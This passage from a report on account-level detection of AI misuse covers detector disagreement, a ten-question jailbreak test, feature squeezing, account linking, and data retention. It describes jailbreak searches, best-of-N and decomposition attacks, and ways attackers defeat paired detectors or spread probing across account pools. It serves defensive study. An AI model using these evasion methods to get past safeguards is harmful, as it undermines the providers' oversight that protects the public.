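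They didn't propose counting disagreements, but variety matters for that purpose too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a two-detector version of the formula given earlier for correlated misses, with separate miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*. If *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, it follows that the chance of a split on an attack is:

split = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

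If each detector misses 20% of attacks and the misses are independent, both miss 4% of attacks and they disagree on 32%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 14% and they disagree on only 13%. When detectors share errors, therefore, more attacks get through and fewer cause a disagreement.

Detectors may disagree more when they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe with two classifiers that read the text. On red-team attacks, the two text classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the better text classifier, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so a request that only the probe flags may well be a harmless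 one from a biologist.

Detectors with different designs may still fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around open models, including a safety classifier, two probes and a filter for odd-looking text, and attacked each one separately to see which of 100 harmful behaviours it let through. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Some behaviours are easier to get out of a model than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the association among pairs that didn't include the safety classifier. The safeguards tended to fail on the same behaviours, but the experiment can't show that their designs were the reason.

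Agreement between safeguards can be falsely reassuring. When they gave all seven safeguards identical attack prompts, four let nearly every answer through unchanged, so those four would almost never disagree with one another. Buying detectors from different companies doesn't guarantee variety. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors agreed on a majority of the cases where both were wrong.

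### The ten-question test

The nearest thing to a full test of the idea is *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model's refusal training with a filter on its answers. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted on them. To simulate each day's attacks, the researchers drew ten prompts at random, favouring those that were popular or rising. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

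An ordinary detector was trained on one month of data and then never updated. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts fixed this and worked as well as retraining on human labels. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, with a request-level false positive rate of 0.1%. But this works only when attacks change slowly, because a detector that misses a completely new technique will label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

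For new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a second system that looks at what the wording does to a model:

1. A moderation filter reads the model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the test stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the wording around it, which it does correctly 95% of the time.
3. The system puts ten other harmful questions into the same wording, sends them to a small model and counts how many different kinds of harm appear in the answers. Five or more count as a jailbreak.

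Each of the ten questions concerns a different kind of harm. If the model ignores the new questions and keeps answering the original one, all ten answers show the same kind of harm and the score stays low. If it refuses them, the wording wasn't a general jailbreak. Only wording that gets many different questions answered will score highly.

The third step is essential. While cleaning the WildChat data, the researchers ran the messages through Mistral-7B, a small open model, and checked by hand about 1,200 messages whose answers the moderation filter had flagged. Only 54 contained a jailbreak of the kind they were looking for. The model and the filter had disagreed on about 6% of all the messages run through Mistral-7B, most of which were ordinary, and over 95% of those disagreements had some other cause. A disagreement should be stronger evidence of a jailbreak with a current model, since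 Mistral-7B often answers harmful questions without one.

With all three steps, the test flagged 1% of harmless requests and 95.9% of the jailbreaks that got a harmful answer. It caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because a failed attempt usually ends at the first step. The weekly retrained detector did better on this data, catching 99.8% at the same false positive rate. But on two automated attacks that were not in the data, the ten-question test caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that got harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

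When the retrained detector missed a jailbreak that had produced a harmful answer, the ten-question test caught it 75% of the time. Adding the test's verdicts to the detector's raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In this dataset, that is roughly four extra jailbreaks caught and 20 extra false alarms. The published percentages are rounded, so the ratio is very approximate, but most disagreements between the two systems seem to have involved innocent requests, even though a sixth of the data consisted of jailbreaks.

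Piet and colleagues tested only single messages containing general-purpose jailbreaks, mostly written by people, and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. They also judged each request separately, so their results don't show how often disagreements between detectors would accumulate in one person's account.

### Feature squeezing and failed attempts

The idea is older than chatbots. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, looked for adversarial images by running one classifier on two versions of the same picture, the original and a simplified copy with fewer colours or smoother detail. A dog should still look like a dog after this treatment, whereas the tiny changes that make up an attack may not survive it. The score is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

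score = Σ |probability for the original − probability for the copy|

The score runs from 0, when the classifier gives both versions identical probabilities, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different label for each. Xu and colleagues used several kinds of simplification, took the largest score, and set the threshold so that about 5% of innocent pictures would exceed it. The table gives the results against attackers who didn't know about the defence.

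| Picture collection | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Innocent pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 20% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 22% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 86% | 25% | 8.3% |

The column of failed attacks matters most for account-level detection. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only one success, but that "the game changes" if the operator can also detect failures during the search, and they suggest using detection to identify malicious clients. A flag was three to five times as likely on a failed attack as on an innocent picture. One flag is weak evidence, but a sequential test with its upper threshold at 99 would need only about 26 to 37 failed attempts on average, if the attempts were independent. A black-box search often takes thousands. The estimate is optimistic because the failed attacks here were finished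 pictures that didn't fool the classifier, and the intermediate queries of a search might be flagged at a different rate.

### From requests to accounts

With language models, specialists are again hard to tell from probers. Suppose that two detectors disagree on 1% of an ordinary user's requests, 10% of a specialist's and 30% of a prober's. One disagreement then multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a prober rather than an ordinary user by 30, but multiplies the odds that it belongs to a prober rather than a specialist by only 3. The table applies a simple count of disagreements to the million accounts from the earlier example (100 probers, 10,000 specialists and 989,900 ordinary users), assuming that every account sends 50 requests and that the disagreements are independent.

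| Splits needed in 50 requests | Probers flagged | Specialists flagged | Ordinary users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5,700 | 140 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96 | 245 | 0 | 28% |
| 13 | 78 | 10 | 0 | 89% |

If an account must have ten splits before it is flagged, no ordinary users are flagged, but some specialists still are. Requiring 13 splits spares nearly all the specialists but misses 22 of the 100 probers. A sequential test comparing probers with specialists would need about 30 requests on average to reach a threshold of 99, about twice the 14 it needed in the earlier example with blocks. With these invented numbers, a split is weaker evidence than a block.

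Disagreement between detectors is a useful signal because it can occur on requests that the provider answers. A user who learns to avoid blocks stops adding to a count of blocks, but a second detector may still silently flag the requests that get through.

This suggests recording which detector raised each flag and how that changes over time. Suppose one detector blocks requests and the other only records them, so the attacker gets feedback only from the first. Early on, both might flag 15 of 20 requests. Forty requests later, the blocking detector might flag one of 20 while the silent one still flags 13. By contrast, if an engineer adds true context to a blocked question, both scores should fall. Falling scores from a single detector couldn't distinguish these two people, so a growing gap between two detectors may be more useful than either score alone. The gap closes if the attacker finds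 something that fools both, so a provider should keep a record of earlier disagreements and not treat their disappearance as reassuring.

No published study seems to have measured how often detectors disagree for different kinds of account. The signal is plausible, but the true rates could be far from 1%, 10% and 30%.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, since it judges a stream of prompts instead of one at a time. Its detector, Persist-3, tests whether any known attack method could have produced the stream. It calculates how unusual each prompt would be for each known method and averages the result over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if even the best-fitting method fits badly three times in a row. Persist-3 found 46% of new attack methods, and a version that used the whole history found 65%. Adding either version to an existing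 filter caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Those streams contained only attacks, so the results don't give a false positive rate for innocent accounts. The method also doesn't use splits, but a provider could adapt it to them by replacing the known attack methods with known kinds of innocent user. It would then raise an alarm only if an account's splits didn't match those expected from any of an ordinary user, a virologist or a penetration tester.

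### Other reasons for a split

Many requests are hard to classify even for a careful reader. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared several language models as judges of harmful answers and found only moderate agreement, even when the judges had identical instructions. It suggests this may be because models draw the line between harmful information and legitimate educational content in different places. Virologists and security engineers work near that line every day, so disagreement about their requests may reflect an unclear policy more than anything they did. A provider could check this by having people review a sample of the disputed requests. If the reviewers can't agree either, the detectors' disagreement shouldn't count against the account.

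Splits also appear when one detector is out of date. The detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months would have disagreed more and more often with the retrained one, even if no individual user's behavior changed. Loosening a filter can also cause splits. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, any older biology filter still running beside it would have disagreed with it about a great deal of harmless work. A provider can correct for much of this by storing each detector's version with its verdict and comparing an account's split rate with that of similar accounts in the same week.

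The hardest problem is an attacker who tries to make the detectors agree. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed that someone with full knowledge of feature squeezing could make the original and simplified pictures produce the same wrong answer. The attack beat one version of the defence on every picture tested. He, Wei and colleagues also beat a combination of three unrelated detectors. Pictures built to fool one of the three fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, so an attacker may get detectors to agree without trying to.

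Xu and colleagues replied with a much stricter threshold on handwritten digits, which cut the attack's success rate to 68%. When they also limited how far the attacker could change any pixel, the rate fell to 1% or less. In another test, without that limit, they randomised the simplification so that the attacker couldn't predict it. This cut the success rate to 17%, but it rose to about 47% when the attacker prepared for several versions at once. The randomised test somewhat supports the random omissions and paraphrases in the Redwood plan, though it used small pictures and the result may not carry over to text.

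The attack aimed at getting agreement between both versions of a picture also took about 60 times as long as an ordinary one, even though the attacker could see inside the classifier. Someone who sees only a chatbot's replies would have to search for an attack by sending requests, and a silent detector would give them no feedback to guide that search.

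## Linking several accounts to one person or operation

Most of the evidence described so far is tied to a single account, so an attacker can leave it behind by opening a new one. Blacklight avoids this by matching queries across all users, but it only catches near-copies. For other queries, a provider has to make extra accounts harder to obtain or work out which existing accounts belong together. Sockpuppet accounts are accounts that one person or operation runs while pretending they are unrelated. Identity linking means inferring from documents, payments, network data or behaviour that accounts share an owner.

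### Why one party can pose as many

The basic theory comes from peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another with nobody in charge. These networks often give the same job to several computers so that one dishonest machine can't spoil the result. That precaution fails if the several computers are really one participant presenting many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proved that a large network with no trusted authority can't rule out such attacks except under unrealistic conditions.

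Without an authority to vouch for them, two identities can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur found that an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants, because any test has to be easy enough for the weakest one. Douceur also found that the tests have to happen simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can pass them one at a time for an unlimited number of identities. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because if three vouchers are enough, three dishonest members can admit as many invented members as they like.

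An AI provider is better placed than these networks because it controls who gets an account. But it doesn't know who its users are, so it relies on governments that issue passports, banks that issue cards and phone companies that issue numbers. Douceur warned that designers should keep this kind of reliance in mind, since an apparently unrelated change can undermine the system. For example, a limit of one account per card number gets weaker when banks start giving each customer several numbers.

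### What a search costs

Suppose that a search for a jailbreak needs *Q* requests, that each account survives *q* requests before the provider bans it, and that a new account costs *c*. The attacker then needs *Q/q* accounts and pays:

cost of accounts = Q × c / q

The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. The table shows what the accounts for an attack of that size would cost, using invented values for *c* and *q*.

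| Entry check and detection | Cost per account | Requests per account | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, slow detection | $1 | 1,000 | 660 | $660 |
| Identity document, slow detection | $50 | 1,000 | 660 | $33,000 |
| Email address, fast detection | $1 | 50 | 13,200 | $13,200 |
| Identity document, fast detection | $50 | 50 | 13,200 | $660,000 |

Identity checks raise *c* and detection lowers *q*, and the two effects multiply. A check that makes accounts 50 times as expensive and a detector that works 20 times as fast together raise the cost of the search a thousandfold. With only one of them, a criminal group with some money could still afford the search.

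Linking can have an even larger effect. An account that survives 50 requests on average has a 2% chance of being banned at each one. If the attacker holds accounts in pools of 100 and the provider bans a whole pool when it catches one account, each pool gets about 50 requests in total, however the attacker divides them. The search then costs $66 million instead of $660,000. Real linking is never this complete, but even partial linking lets the provider ban accounts that the attacker has paid for and hasn't used yet.

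The formula leaves out the price of the requests and the time it takes to obtain accounts. It also doesn't cover an attacker who needs only a few requests, for whom even a $50 account is cheap.

### Checks at entry

Payment is the least intrusive check, since paying customers already give a card number. Requiring a phone number raises *c* a little, but phone companies reassign numbers, so a new customer can inherit one that a banned user gave up. Requiring identity documents raises *c* much more. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical, unexpired government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic requires this only for certain uses and as part of some safety checks, so most users can open an account without it.

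OpenAI introduced something similar for organisations that want its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported that one government ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that not every organisation would qualify. A person can still verify about four organisations a year, so the waiting period greatly slows the problem Douceur identified with tests that don't happen simultaneously, but doesn't remove it. A permanent limit would be stricter, but it would also stop people who change jobs or start a second company from verifying their new organisation.

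Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted users of their separate biology model to show a passport, partly to make second accounts hard to get and partly so that the authorities could prosecute a would-be bioterrorist. The case for requiring passports is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, because everyone would have to show one to stop a few people.

Identity documents work only if each person can get just one usable identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method of ensuring this. In practice, somebody has to check people manually or in person, which is slow and expensive. Somebody also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

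Some researchers would like to establish that a user is one real person without learning which person. In these proposals for proof of personhood, a trusted issuer checks someone once and gives them a digital credential containing a secret. When they open an account, their device combines the secret with the name of the service:

pseudonym = f(secret, service)

Here *f* is a function that nobody can run backwards, and a cryptographic proof shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing whose it is. A second account made with the same credential at the same service has the same pseudonym, so the service can refuse it or enforce a ban without knowing the person's name. Other services see different pseudonyms, which protects privacy but prevents one AI company from using the pseudonym to enforce another's ban. The scheme needs a trustworthy issuer, and it can't stop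 people from selling or lending their credentials.

### SynchroTrap

After accounts are created, a provider can look for groups that behave alike. The established precedent is SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the idea with 450 accounts that uploaded spam photos advertising diet pills. Over a week, these accounts uploaded photos at similar times from a few network addresses, while the uploads of 450 ordinary accounts were far more spread out in time and came from many more addresses.

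Cao and colleagues think the reason is largely economic. Machines cost money to rent or take over, and customers who buy fake followers want them by a deadline, so an operator runs many accounts from a few machines in a short time. SynchroTrap looks for the result in five steps:

1. It records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either where the action came from, such as a network address, or what it was aimed at, such as a page or an app.
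2. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen close together, for instance within an hour.
3. It calculates each pair's similarity over a longer period, such as a week.
4. It links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats all accounts connected by a chain of links as one group.
5. It discards groups below a minimum size, which Facebook's security team set at 200 accounts.

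The similarity is the share of the two accounts' combined actions that match:

similarity = matches / (actions of A + actions of B − matches)

If two accounts each have ten actions and eight match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8) ≈ 0.67. Facebook kept its thresholds secret.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups containing more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples by hand.

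| Activity | Groups | Accounts | Share of sample confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

For three of these activities, Facebook could compare SynchroTrap's results with those of its older detectors. The older detectors had missed 76% of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for page likes, 89% of those it flagged for Instagram follows and 98% of those it flagged for logins. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

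Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap restrains even an attacker with unlimited accounts, because only a limited number of accounts can act on one object without any two of them looking too similar. They prove an upper limit on that number, but with hourly windows over a week the limit has 50 digits. The true limit may be far lower, but the August results are much better evidence for SynchroTrap than the proof.

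An AI provider could use the same method with a payment card, a prompt template or a blocked question as the object. A search for a jailbreak might leave another clue, because the attacker has to carry the findings from account to account. If a new account's first request closely resembles the last wording that a banned account tried, the two accounts are probably related, though they may belong to different people who read the same forum. The provider would have to drop the 200-account minimum, since a person probing with a dozen accounts would never reach it. But that minimum limits false positives, and without it the method would also flag many families and office teams.

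### Proxy networks of fraudulent accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic links about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to campaigns by three Chinese AI labs. The accounts held over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The labs wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and were not trying to probe its safety filters.

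DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns, and Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the lab. Moonshot, with over 3.4 million exchanges, used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic identified the lab by matching request data to the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Thousands of accounts moving together would be a useful sign of common control, although many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day.

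Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Individual prompts could look harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

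More campaigns followed. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) covers a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, and Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures up to July. The number of exchanges per account shows how little each account may need to do.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
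| Three labs, February report | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day. No reasonable per-account limit would catch that, so the operation can be detected only by linking the accounts.

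The most important lesson for a provider worried about probing is that accounts are available in bulk. One proxy network was running more than the 13,200 accounts in the cost example. Shared payments, timing and network data can also link accounts regardless of what their owner wants from the model. Volume is less likely to be as useful for detecting probing as it is for detecting distillation. A distiller needs vast numbers of answers in a few areas, but the 660,000-query search would have been about 4% of the traffic in the February report, and a person trying out ideas by hand might send a few hundred requests. The February report shows that linking can find large operations, but it gives no error rate for Anthropic's links, so it is unclear how many honest customers are linked by mistake.

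Resale also complicates the cost formula, because customers of a shared pool split the cost of each account and each may pay far less than *c*. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts involved had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace a pool to the organisation behind it instead of banning accounts one at a time. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), named six companies and recommended correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

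Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. Students and security researchers are among the people most likely to use a model in borderline ways, so they now face extra checks at sign-up as well as extra blocks afterwards.

### When linked accounts don't share an owner

Linking has a base-rate problem of its own, since it judges pairs of accounts and there are a great many pairs. A million accounts form about 500 billion of them. If one operation runs 1,000 of the accounts, only one pair in a million belongs to it. Suppose that two accounts with the same owner have a 50% chance of using the same network address. The likelihood ratio for a shared address is then:

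0.5 / share of all accounts that use the address

When two accounts share a home IP address that serves four accounts, the odds that both belong to the same operation are multiplied by 125,000, which raises the chance from one in a million to about 11%. For a university address with 20,000 accounts, the multiplier is 25 and the chance is only one in 40,000. Cao and colleagues found that a few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. A detector that gives every shared address the same weight will therefore be badly wrong about anyone on a large network.

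A university can produce the other signals as well. If 250 students on a course paste the same assignment into a chatbot during the same class, their accounts share an IP address, an hour and most of a prompt. The group is also large enough to meet SynchroTrap's size threshold. Their activity during the rest of the week should distinguish them from a coordinated operation, because they ask about different things at different times, but that doesn't help students who use the account only for coursework.

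Multiplying the likelihood ratios for a shared home address and a shared payment card overstates the evidence, because families share both for the same reason. If the card also has a likelihood ratio of 125,000, multiplying it by the ratio for the address gives odds of more than 15,000 to 1 that two accounts belong to the operation. But suppose that 80% of one owner's accounts at an address share a card, compared with 40% of relatives' accounts. The card then only doubles the odds, raising the chance from 11% to 20%. The shared card shows who pays for the accounts, but not who sends the requests, since a mother may pay for her son's account.

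Correctly linking the accounts in a reseller's proxy network to one operator can still be misleading, because the requests come from many people, some of whom don't know where their requests go. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If one of these customers asked about a virus and another about a toxin, the account's history would appear to show one person interested in both. Anthropic has good reason to ban the accounts, since the reseller is breaking its rules. But the combined history isn't evidence that any customer was probing, and a provider shouldn't hold it against a customer who later opens a legitimate account.

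Stolen accounts are the most awkward case, because the link correctly identifies who controls the account now, but the ban falls on the real owner. This is common. Facebook's security team classified a sample of the malicious accounts that SynchroTrap had caught installing apps, and found that 29% were fake and 64% belonged to real people but had been taken over by attackers, who used malware or tricked the owner. The table above counts all of these as correct detections. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a company's software to the provider. A stolen key comes with the real customer's history and any identity check the customer has passed, so stricter checks at entry make stolen keys more valuable.

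Facebook allowed for this by requiring users of accounts in large groups to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, or enter a code sent by text message, which a real owner could do. To avoid undoing the owner's own actions, it cancelled only those that matched at least one action of every other account in the group. This leniency let some attackers return, and between 5% and 15% of the accounts, depending on the activity, were caught twice. The equivalent for an AI provider would be to replace the stolen key, keep the customer's account open and mark the thief's requests so that they don't count against the customer later. An abrupt change in the account's requests, or in where its traffic comes from, can help show when the key was stolen.

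### How one wrong link spreads a verdict

SynchroTrap treats accounts as one group if any chain of links connects them, so a single similar pair is enough to merge two groups. Cao and colleagues chose this rule partly because it is easy to compute for hundreds of millions of users. But suppose that a prober runs 300 accounts, that the 250 students form a group of their own, and that the detector wrongly links one unrelated pair in 100,000. There are 75,000 pairs with one account in each group, so the chance of at least one wrong link between them is:

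1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^75,000 ≈ 53%

If the provider bans whole groups, 250 students lose their accounts because one student's account resembled one of the prober's. The minimum group size doesn't protect them, because wrongly merging two groups creates a larger and therefore more suspicious one.

The provider could require at least five links between two groups of accounts before merging them. If wrong links occurred independently, this would cut the chance of a wrong merger from 53% to about 0.1%. But they often occur together, since one unrecognised shared network can create hundreds at once, so it also makes sense to require links of different kinds.

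Certainty that two accounts belong to the same person should also decline with the number of links between them. If each link has a 90% chance of being right, an account five links away from a confirmed prober has only a 59% chance (0.9^5) of belonging to the same person, even before allowing for stolen accounts. A provider could store that probability with the account as one more piece of evidence, instead of labeling every account in the chain a "prober" and losing the uncertainty.

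In a plan from Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose that a company that finds someone working on a bioweapon should consider banning their close associates too, at least temporarily, and should take links to banned people into account in later identity checks. This seems defensible for a handful of cases that experts have confirmed, when the associates are known colleagues, but it would be a terrible rule when a detector has inferred the association from a shared network.

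### Privacy, exclusion and the providers' replies

Verifying users' identities prevents many of these linking errors, since two students' passports show that they are different people. But it reduces privacy, because a document check connects what people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers' secrets to their legal names. It also creates a collection of passport photos and selfies that someone could steal.

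Anthropic replies that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. It also says it asks for only the data it needs, encrypts that data and doesn't train models on it. These measures answer worries about marketing and careless storage reasonably well, but they can't remove the connection between the account and the name, because making that connection is the purpose of the check. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will hand over verification data when the law requires it.

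Others can't pass the check. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents, which rules out someone whose only current ID is on their phone or who is waiting for a replacement passport. To verify an organisation, OpenAI requires an ID from a country where it offers its API. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company is "unable to provide any exceptions".

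A user with a valid document may still be denied access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer complained that Persona had accepted their ID but OpenAI still denied them access, with no explanation and no second attempt. OpenAI now lists common reasons for failure, including blurry or expired documents and details that don't match the account. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. These measures are sensible for people who submitted a bad photograph, but they do little for people who have no acceptable document.

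Asking only suspicious accounts for documents reduces the burden on everyone else. Anthropic does this when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail to verify. In the earlier base-rate example, a detector flagged 95 probers and about 5,000 innocent accounts. If the provider asked all of them for ID and one innocent user in ten couldn't or wouldn't comply, about 500 innocent people would lose access. That is far fewer than 5,000, but about five for every prober flagged. A prober with a genuine passport would also pass the check.

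## Keeping records long enough to see a pattern

Every method described so far, from counting blocks to linking accounts, depends on a record of earlier requests. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers, so there is little history to examine. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that checking these customers' requests one at a time was no longer enough for their strongest models, but they disagreed at first about who should hold the record.

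### Does detection need stored text?

The argument for retention is short:

1. Some attacks show only across many requests.
2. Comparing requests requires storing them.
3. So a provider that stores nothing can't detect those attacks.

The Trajectory Labs tests described earlier support the first premise. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives a simpler example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, and either conversation on its own could be a student's homework.

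The second premise is weaker. A detector has to store something, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), but it doesn't have to store text. Wald's sequential test, for example, needs only one running score per account. Nearly all providers also store some data already. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention. If those customers turn on prompt caching, which speeds up repeated prompts, Anthropic also temporarily keeps hashed versions of their prompts.

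A provider could keep several things instead of the full text:

| What the provider keeps | What it can still see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of requests and flags | An account that keeps running into the filter | Whether the user reworded one question or asked many different ones |
| Filter scores, in order | Scores that fall after a block | Why they fell, and any harmful project made of low-scoring pieces |
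| Fingerprints of the wording | Near-copies, from one account or several | Rewordings that share few words |
| Encodings of the meaning | Rewordings, and some requests with a shared purpose | Small details that make a request innocent |

Anthropic's first example of an attack that requires retention is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. This is a poor example, because flags and fingerprints together would show an account sending near-copies of a request after each block, even if the provider stored none of the text.

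The case for storing text is much stronger for decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces that would leave little trace in counts, scores or fingerprints. Encodings might reveal the pieces' shared purpose, but any that did would also show whoever holds them what the customer is working on, losing much of the privacy that not storing text was meant to protect.

Stored text also lets a provider look for things it didn't know to check at the time. If it learns about a new jailbreak on the 20th of the month, it can search the text for earlier uses. Stored scores may not reveal them, because the scores come from the filter that the jailbreak fooled. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a similar reason, that retention "allows us to research and mitigate jailbreaks". Text can also clear an innocent user. A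 reviewer who sees only 20 flags can't tell that the flagged messages follow a virology syllabus.

A provider that stores full text still has to choose how long to keep it. An attacker who makes 100 requests over a year averages about eight every 30 days, but the sequential test in the earlier example needed about 14 on average to tell a prober from a specialist. The provider can keep the running score after it deletes the text, but then nobody can check whether the score was right.

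### The 30-day rule and its revision

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' storage of the full text of all prompts and answers for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. This changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but organisations with zero data retention had to switch storage on to use the new models.

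By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain circumstances, for example after an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an exception in Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, about 24 times as long as other content. When the filter flags harmless text by mistake, users therefore lose privacy as well as the answer they wanted.

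Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark and would have had to let Anthropic store its secret test questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, but called the rule essential.

OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, and previewed a monitoring system to go with it. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored text to the customer's cloud. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away from the rule after pushback from enterprises. That is right about where the text goes, but Anthropic still wants a record that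 its systems can search. Organisations with zero data retention that didn't qualify for the new arrangement remained under the June rule.

Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. This is hard to reconcile with calling storage essential a few weeks earlier. Perhaps Anthropic thought the risk from large, well-known companies was low enough to accept for a few months. But its announcement mentions attackers who steal enterprise customers' credentials, and an attacker using stolen credentials looks like the legitimate customer.

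Anthropic has since released the system as a public beta (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 24 November 2026). It works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's is planned.

### Two designs

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, where it can use its own encryption keys and access rules.
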